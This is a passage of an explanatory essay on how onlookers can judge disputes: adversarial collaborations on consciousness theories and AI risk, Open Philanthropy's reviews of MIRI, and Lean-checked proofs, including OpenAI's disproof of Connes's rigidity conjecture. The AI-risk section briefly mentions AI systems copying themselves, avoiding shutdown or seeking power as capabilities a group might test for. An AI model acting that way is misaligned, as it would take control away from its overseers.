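The best-known recent adversarial collaboration also followed a wager. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* connects the concession with the first results of the Cogitate Consortium, which compared two leading theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2025) reports the consortium's full results.

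Stanislas Dehaene is a leading proponent of *global neuronal workspace theory*, which holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its proponents expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex.

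Before the experiment, proponents of both theories and a group of neutral researchers registered the design, the competing predictions and how they would interpret possible results. The neutral researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images for different lengths of time while recording their brain activity in three ways.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
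|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the image? | At the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | In both, but some details were missing at the front |
| When is it there? | As long as the image is visible | In a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted as long as the image, and the second burst was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | Frontal and visual areas | No lasting synchronization at the back, but some between frontal and visual areas |

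Each theory failed at something its proponents had said was important. The Max Planck Institute in Frankfurt that led the study said in a press release, *Rethinking Consciousness* (idw, 2025), that the results challenge core assumptions of both theories. None of the leading theorists gave up their theory. Supporters of both blamed much of the failure on the limits of the measurements and the task. This is reasonable up to a point, because electrodes cover only patches of the brain, and people may pay little attention to the moment when an image disappears. But the theorists knew how the experiment would work when they made their predictions.

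In September 2023, after the first results but before the *Nature* paper, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news reports had presented it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. In their view, the experiment had tested predictions about the brain that some theorists had made but that did not follow from the theory's central claims. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls 2023 a particularly low point in an often bitter debate.

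For the reasons given in earlier sections, the word "pseudoscience" and the number of signatures are weak evidence. The complaint about the predictions is more serious, and it applies to any adversarial collaboration. If a prediction doesn't follow from a theory's central claims, the result is weak evidence about the theory whether the prediction succeeds or fails. An onlooker can ask the theorists what they would give up if the prediction failed. If they would give up only the prediction, the experiment isn't testing the theory.

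Even so, the study gave onlookers some reason to lower their confidence in both theories. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone had given each theory a 30% chance of being right, and all the other theories together 40%. If the results had a probability of 0.2 if either of the two was right, and 0.5 if another theory was, each of the two would fall to 19% and the rest together would rise to 62%. There are many other theories. According to PsyPost, one review in 2022 listed 22 that are based in the biology of the brain, and another in 2024 counted more than 200 of all kinds.

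### Sceptics and worried experts on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a question that no experiment can settle for decades. It asked 22 people for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on short-term predictions. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most worked on AI safety or related research. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the project and recommended some of the worried participants.

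*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project held in April and May 2023. In moderated video calls, a sceptic and a worried participant summarized each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change their estimates most on average. Most of these questions would be settled by 2030.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
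|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
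| Chance of a severe bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The arguments caused little of the small convergence in the second and third rows. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had said. An earlier section treated such restatements as a sign of a productive exchange, but here they clarified what the two groups disagreed about without bringing their estimates much closer.

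The participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If nobody had found such abilities by then, the worried participants would become somewhat less worried. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

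Part of the reason is mathematical. People can't consistently expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because they would then have reason to move already. Their current estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant at 25% who thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, the estimate would drop to 6.2%, so if it doesn't, the estimate must rise to 29.7%:

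$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

For the same reason, a sceptic who gives an event a 0.1% probability can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Two sides who disagree strongly about a distant event are therefore unlikely to find a single question about the next few years that both expect to matter.

The two groups also cared about different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Their views rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

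In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. An AI won it in 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will change the world slowly. But the participants in the 2023 project did not treat progress in most AI abilities as a crux, so by their own account such a result should hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

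Asking about extinction may also have made the groups look further apart than they were. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected to its emphasis on extinction, because the reader thought an extremely bad outcome of some kind was perhaps five times as likely. The last row of the table partly supports this objection, since the groups' forecasts for a wider range of harms over a thousand years were fairly close, at 30% and 40%. But the groups also differed in the row about killing more than 60% of people, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

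Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* and described it as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. Onlookers can still use its findings. Both groups put the chance that powerful AI is possible this century near 90%, so arguing about that would not address their disagreement. The study also gives onlookers a list of questions to check in 2030.

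### Whether anyone changes their mind

Kahneman said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." But about a third of the participants Isch and colleagues surveyed said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. A quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Still, nobody said that the results had favoured the other side, and five thought that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted complete defeat.

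This could mean that participants protect their theories, or that both sides are usually partly right. An arbiter of several projects favoured the second explanation, saying that the results tended to show both sides "were perhaps exaggerating beforehand". The survey can't show which explanation is right, because participants described their own changes of mind afterwards. It probably also makes the method look better than it is, because only 29 of the 87 people contacted answered, and none of them came from a project that had collapsed. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

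Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that adversarial collaborations are rare, do not overcome the participants' biases, and too often end by calling for more research. It proposes using AI to help declare winners. The complaint about rarity is fair, but the one about calling for more research is less fair, because an honest test of two exaggerated claims should often have no winner.

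Newer projects have had mixed results. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested whether conservatives, people at both political extremes or neither group are worse at revising their beliefs in response to evidence. They preregistered two American studies with a total of 6,181 participants. The paper's subtitle, "The answer depends on the question", suggests that no camp won outright.

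*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes an adversarial collaboration in which the two camps moved closer. They disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and in particular about whether the error is larger when the faces belong to a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models sorted the two sides' claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. In two registered experiments, the error was larger for faces from the viewer's local minority, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The researchers did not run the same dispute without AI, so nobody knows how much the models contributed. The models may have helped most by making the collaboration easier to start, since neither side had to accept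 the other's description of the disagreement.

### When the opponents are unwilling

An adversarial collaboration needs two willing opponents, and researchers who suspect that their theory is weak have good reason to refuse. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers are often reluctant at first and calls for journals to build the method into peer review. When a theory's main defenders won't take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who have worked with them.

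A researcher's refusal to take part in a joint test is only weak evidence that the critic is right, because busy people refuse for ordinary reasons and a joint study takes more effort than a normal one. Suppose 30% of researchers whose results are sound would agree to a joint test, compared with 15% of those whose results are wrong. An onlooker who gave the critic a 20% chance of being right would raise it to only 23% after a refusal but lower it to 11% after an acceptance, so an acceptance is more informative. The same reasoning applies to a critic who turns down a fair test, though lack of time is an unlikely reason if the critic has written about little else for six years.

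The hiring committee votes on Thursday, which is too soon for a joint study, but the second step of the procedure takes only two emails. The committee member can ask the critic what would show that the lemma is true, and ask the candidate what would show that it is false. Suppose the critic replies that a proof of the case where n is even would be enough, and the candidate says that the lemma was never meant to cover that case. The committee member then knows that the two are arguing about different statements, and can ask which one the theorem needs.

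## Using outside reviewers and machine-checked proofs

When opponents can't agree on a test, an onlooker with some money can hire a specialist from outside the dispute. In mathematics, an onlooker can also ask for a computer-checked proof, which requires much less trust in people. Either method covers only the question it was used to answer, so the onlooker has to know exactly what that question was.

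### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

In 2016, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's researchers wrote mathematical papers about idealized reasoners, for example on how a program should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved. They hoped this theory would eventually help people build safe AI. Open Philanthropy's staff couldn't judge the mathematics themselves, and few academics worked on the same questions.

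MIRI sent Open Philanthropy a handful of recent results that it considered noteworthy. The funder had asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would achieve. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, reviewed papers, as did eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors. One of the funder's staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the work was supposed to make AI safer. The funder's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

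The reviewers tentatively concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. One summary of the meeting was that the papers amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI disagreed and continued to defend such basic theory as necessary preparation for safe AI. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, an amount meant to show that it saw real value in the organization without fully endorsing it.

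In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very positive review of a newer MIRI paper on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. The other reason was that the funder was by then supporting many more AI safety groups, so a larger grant no longer looked like an outsized endorsement of one approach. Most of its technical advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's work.

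### Who picks the reviewers, and what they are asked

All four technical advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different research agenda. That doesn't make them wrong, and qualified people with no agenda of their own would have been hard to find in 2016. But it matters more when weighing their opinion of whether MIRI's approach was promising than when weighing their opinion of whether a proof was correct.

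The outside professors could judge whether a theorem was true and how hard it was to prove. They had no special authority on whether it would help anyone control a powerful AI decades later, because that depended on guesses about future AI. An onlooker who hears that "the reviews were negative" should therefore ask which question the reviewers answered. The National Research Council's report on temperature reconstructions was easier to use partly because it gave separate conclusions about the centring method, the curve and the claim about the longer period.

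It also helps to know how many reviewers somebody consulted. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of being enthusiastic about valuable research and a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about research of little value. If a funder picks one reviewer in advance and gets an enthusiastic review, the likelihood ratio is 4. If the funder asks a dozen people and reports only that at least one was enthusiastic, the ratio is

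$$\frac{1-0.6^{12}}{1-0.9^{12}} \approx \frac{0.998}{0.718} \approx 1.4$$

Applying this calculation to the 2017 grant would be unfair, because the enthusiastic reviewer had read a newer paper, not the ones that had left others unimpressed. Open Philanthropy was also deciding whether the research had some chance of being extremely valuable, and one excellent judge's enthusiasm is more relevant to that than to whether the research is probably valuable. The hiring committee has an easier job because it can ask a specialist whom neither side suggested whether the proof of the lemma holds when n is even, and ask for the reasons in writing.

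Even a narrow question can be too much for reviewers to check fully. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on large computer calculations, and after about four years a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole argument. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 years of human work and that the result ran to some 500,000 lines.

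### What Lean's kernel checks

The largest library of mathematics written in Lean contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, all available for use in new proofs. Lean translates a finished proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks whether they lead to the stated theorem. The result doesn't depend on whether the author is famous, rude or paid by a competitor, so most of the indirect signs in earlier sections are unnecessary for judging whether the proof establishes that theorem. Voevodsky turned to computer-checked proof after finding errors in his own published work.

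People used to spend years writing machine-checked proofs, but AI now does most of that work. According to Hales, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody will read a proof that long, so readers have to know which parts they can safely skip.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, lists three things that the kernel's approval leaves open. A file can add its own axioms, which amounts to assuming something instead of proving it. It can also take shortcuts, such as leaving a "sorry" in place of a missing proof or handing part of the check to a larger and less trusted program. Simple commands and text searches reveal both. The remaining possibility is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its title suggests, and for that somebody has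 to read the statement.

The kernel might also contain a bug. Lean users can reduce this risk with a tool called Comparator, which checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate "challenge" file. According to Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, a user can also have a second, independently written kernel check the proof, and the result is then reliable if either kernel is correct. Hales also considers whether Lean's logical foundations are sound, and cites 1997 work showing that they are closely equivalent to ordinary set theory plus some assumptions about very large infinities.

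### The step that people still have to check

A formal statement can be true without expressing the claim it was meant to capture. "Every prime number between 24 and 28 is a perfect square" is a correct theorem, because there are no primes between 24 and 28. In Lean, subtracting one counting number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and an author who forgets this can prove something different from what they intended. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, empty theorems and unsound axioms.

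Two different theorems can also share a headline. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. One Lean proof on Reservoir shows that, for any constant C, some large sets of points have more than

$$n^{\,1 + C/\log\log n}$$

such pairs. That contradicts the conjecture. An earlier disproof by an OpenAI model gave a larger number of pairs, more than n to the power 1 + δ for a fixed δ above zero. The description of the Lean proof says plainly that its result is the weaker one, but someone who read only "Erdős conjecture disproved, checked in Lean" would not know which theorem the computer had checked.

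Human reviewers were the first to verify OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter version that they checked themselves, along with comments on where its ideas came from. A Lean file doesn't provide such comments or an explanation that mathematicians can easily learn from. Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on one of the problems that OpenAI's model later solved, said he presumed the new proof was correct but the Lean version gave him no understanding of it.

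A machine-checked proof doesn't settle who deserves credit either. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quotes Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, who accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. His complaint could be justified even if the Lean proof is correct. OpenAI answered that it was meeting the usual standards for mathematicians and that it planned small updates to its paper.

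Even so, some specialists now treat a Lean proof as the normal reason to believe a surprising result. In December 2026, OpenAI posted two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that a four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere must also match the ordinary sphere for calculus. The first had a Lean proof, and the second used a method that Kim Morrison had helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted with the second disproof but joked that, without a Lean proof, "maybe it is nonsense!" Because the first disproof has a Lean proof, the conjecture is false even if the second disproof is wrong.

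The committee member could use the same approach for the lemma. The critic and the candidate would first agree on a formal statement of it, which might take a page. Anyone could then submit a Lean proof of that statement or its negation. The choice of statement matters for the same reason as in the attempt to formalize Mochizuki's theory.

### Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an unreleased version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. One result disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Alain Connes made in the early 1980s.

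The conjecture is about *groups*, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo. The four rotations of a square (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group. So do the four moves that leave a rectangle looking the same: doing nothing, flipping it left to right, flipping it top to bottom, and turning it halfway round. These two groups are different because it takes four quarter turns to bring the square back to its starting position, while every move of the rectangle undoes itself.

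Mathematicians can build a *von Neumann algebra* from any group, a system in which the group's operations can be added together as well as combined. This can lose information about the group. For example, the square's rotations and the rectangle's moves both give an algebra that amounts to lists of four complex numbers, added and multiplied place by place, so no one could tell from the algebra alone which group it came from.

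Connes conjectured that this can't happen if a group satisfies two conditions:

- It has *infinite conjugacy classes* (ICC). A conjugate of an operation g is what one gets by doing some other operation h backwards, then g, then h. In an ICC group, every operation except "do nothing" has infinitely many different conjugates.
- It has *Kazhdan's property (T)*, a kind of rigidity. Roughly, whenever the group acts by rotations and reflections on a space, possibly of infinite dimension, and barely moves some direction, there is another direction that it doesn't move at all.

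In the MathWorld entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Weisstein writes the conjecture as L(G) = L(H) ⇒ G = H, where L stands for the algebra and the equals signs mean "has the same structure as". Disproving it requires two different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra.

OpenAI's counterexample is somewhat like the square and the rectangle. Each of its two groups contains a set of operations that can be done in any order. In one group, doing any of these operations twice cancels it out, while in the other, some must be done four times. A second set of operations rearranges the first. This makes each whole group rigid enough to satisfy Connes's conditions while keeping the two groups' algebras the same. The Lean proof is 37,000 lines long.

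### Nielsen's objection

The next day, J. L. Nielsen posted a paper arguing that the disproof was invalid. Nielsen had followed the construction through the 37,000 lines, listed where each mathematical object appeared, and concluded that one of the two groups neither was ICC nor had property (T). Nielsen also wrote two objections in Lean. The paper's abstract ends with "The conjecture remains open," as quoted without comment in September by the social media account theHigherGeometer (2026).

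梦晨 reported this as a refutation in an article published on 4 August by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The headline was that a mathematician had rejected OpenAI's result within 24 hours. 梦晨 admitted that ordinary people couldn't really follow the proof, and quoted no other specialist on whether Nielsen was right, but correctly explained that Lean checks a formal statement and not whether the statement means what people think it means.

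OpenAI's Lean file proves that both groups are ICC, and Nielsen's is supposed to show that one of them isn't. If both files were correct and used the same group and definitions, together they would prove a contradiction, and Lean itself would be broken. It is far more likely that they describe different groups or use different definitions. A Lean file that compiles without errors is therefore no evidence for Nielsen's objection until someone has shown that it is about OpenAI's group.

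According to the article, Nielsen offered three possible explanations for how OpenAI's code could have passed the check.

| Possible explanation | Could the kernel miss it? | Would OpenAI's counterexample fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The code's definition of property (T) is not Kazhdan's | Yes | Possibly |
| The proof covers part of the group but claims the whole | No, if the final theorem names the whole group | Yes, but the kernel would have rejected the proof |
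| The group in the code is not the one in the written explanation | Yes | No, because the group in the code would still be a counterexample |

The conjecture could survive OpenAI's proof only if the first explanation is correct, and testing that explanation means reading the definition of property (T) and the few definitions it depends on. Yet Nielsen spent much of the effort on the middle of the proof, arguing that a chain of lemmas about the ICC condition might not cover every element of the group, which is the kind of gap the kernel is good at finding.

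Nielsen also wrote that the other group might well be ICC, but that this wouldn't change the conclusion. It would change the conclusion if the two groups have the same algebra. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper hosted by Anthropic, recalls two older theorems that explain why. Murray and von Neumann's theorem means that whether a group is ICC can be determined from its algebra alone. Connes and Jones's theorem means the same for property (T) among ICC groups. So if two groups have the same algebra and one is ICC with property (T), the other is too. To defeat the counterexample, Nielsen would have to show that neither group meets both conditions or that their algebras differ.

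No specialist seems to have published a point-by-point answer to Nielsen, and in mid-September the quoted abstract still called the disproof invalid. Given these arguments, the objection to OpenAI's code is very likely wrong, but a short reply from an operator algebras expert who had read the definitions would be better evidence.

### Two more counterexamples

The claim that the conjecture remains open is much easier to judge, because OpenAI's groups are not the only counterexample. Zhou (2026) constructs a different pair in *ICC Property (T) Groups Without W\*-Superrigidity*, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement.

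The Anthropic-hosted paper gives a third pair. It is probably the work Levent Alpöge announced within a day or so of OpenAI's release. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Alpöge said that Anthropic's model Fable had solved five of the ten problems, including this one, without internet access.

| Counterexample | What differs between the two groups | How the proof tells them apart | Checking |
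|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The part whose operations can be done in any order | Only one group has operations that take four repetitions | Full Lean proof |
| Zhou | How the second set of operations rearranges the first | Only one of the two arrangements splits completely into simple pieces | Selected parts in Lean, the rest by Zhou |
| Anthropic-hosted paper | How the two parts fit together | Only one group contains a matching copy of its second part | Written proof |

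OpenAI's and Zhou's counterexamples use the same general idea. The algebra records the first part of the group only as a space of points, with a way of measuring volume and a rule for how the second part moves the points. If rearranging the points makes the volumes and movements of two groups match, their algebras are the same, even if the rearrangement does not preserve the groups' own rules. In the third pair, the points and their movements already match, but the groups differ by a twist in how the operations of the second part combine. The proof leaves the points in place and removes the twist by multiplying those operations by suitable functions on the space, which exist in the algebra but not in the group.

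The first two counterexamples share an idea, so they are not entirely separate evidence. But Nielsen's objection was about whether one particular group was ICC and had property (T), not about that idea.

That objection has little force against the third pair. Its first group combines lists of four whole numbers with certain 4 × 4 matrices of whole numbers, and is a textbook example of a group with property (T). The second group shares a large subgroup with the first, which is enough to give it property (T) as well. Parts of the ICC argument take only a line. If v and m are lists of four whole numbers and −I is the matrix that reverses every sign, then

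$$(m, I)\,(v, -I)\,(m, I)^{-1} = (v + 2m,\, -I)$$

Each choice of m gives a different conjugate, so an operation of the form (v, −I) has infinitely many of them. The paper deals with the remaining operations separately.

Zhou's paper also describes OpenAI's groups, without reservation, as ICC groups with property (T) and the same algebra. Zhou understood the construction well enough to compare it in detail with a rival one, and would have had the first valid disproof if OpenAI's had failed. Zhou's acceptance is therefore stronger evidence than a friend's would be, for the same reason that a hostile specialist's approval of the lemma would be.

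Connes's original conjecture is false. Zhou writes that specialists already thought it was too broad. Zhou's paper leaves open a narrower version, which covers only certain groups that come from geometry. The question in that version is whether the algebra determines the geometry behind the groups.

### What onlookers could have checked in the first week

Most of this evidence was available by 4 August, and some of it required no mathematics. OpenAI's chapter mentioned Zhou's independent counterexample, as noze reported on the day of the announcement. Anyone who read "the conjecture remains open" could have asked what was wrong with Zhou's proof. Suppose an onlooker gave OpenAI's disproof a 10% chance of failing and Zhou's, which was still a manuscript, a 20% chance. If the two risks were independent, the chance of both failing would be 2%. The two disproofs share an idea, which might raise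 that chance to 5%.

The Lean files were public too. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the report in the repository that no step was missing. noze found that the ten main files contained no "sorry", no extra axioms and none of the riskier shortcuts. A search of the whole repository found "sorry" only in the challenge files, which are supposed to state a theorem and leave its proof blank. Someone who searched for the word without checking which files contained it could have raised a false alarm.

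The repository also listed the exact name and location of each main theorem, so a reader could compare twelve statements with their titles instead of reading 249 pages of argument. It gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI programs had reviewed it. On 1 August, a careful onlooker could therefore have relied on the logic of the proof but still had reason to ask a human expert to read the definitions. That would have been a good use of a paid reviewer, and someone who knew both Lean and operator algebras could probably have done it in a few hours.

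Another quick check was to see whether OpenAI had overlooked the two conditions. OpenAI released reasoning notes alongside the proofs, and their contents list includes a section on why the groups should be ICC and another on property (T). This doesn't show that the arguments are correct, but it makes a simple oversight less likely.

An onlooker could also have asked Nielsen to name one operation in OpenAI's group, other than "do nothing", that has only finitely many conjugates, and to write it using the definitions in OpenAI's file. If the group failed the ICC condition, such an operation would exist, and the computer could check it. QbitAI's reporter could have emailed Nielsen that request before writing the headline.
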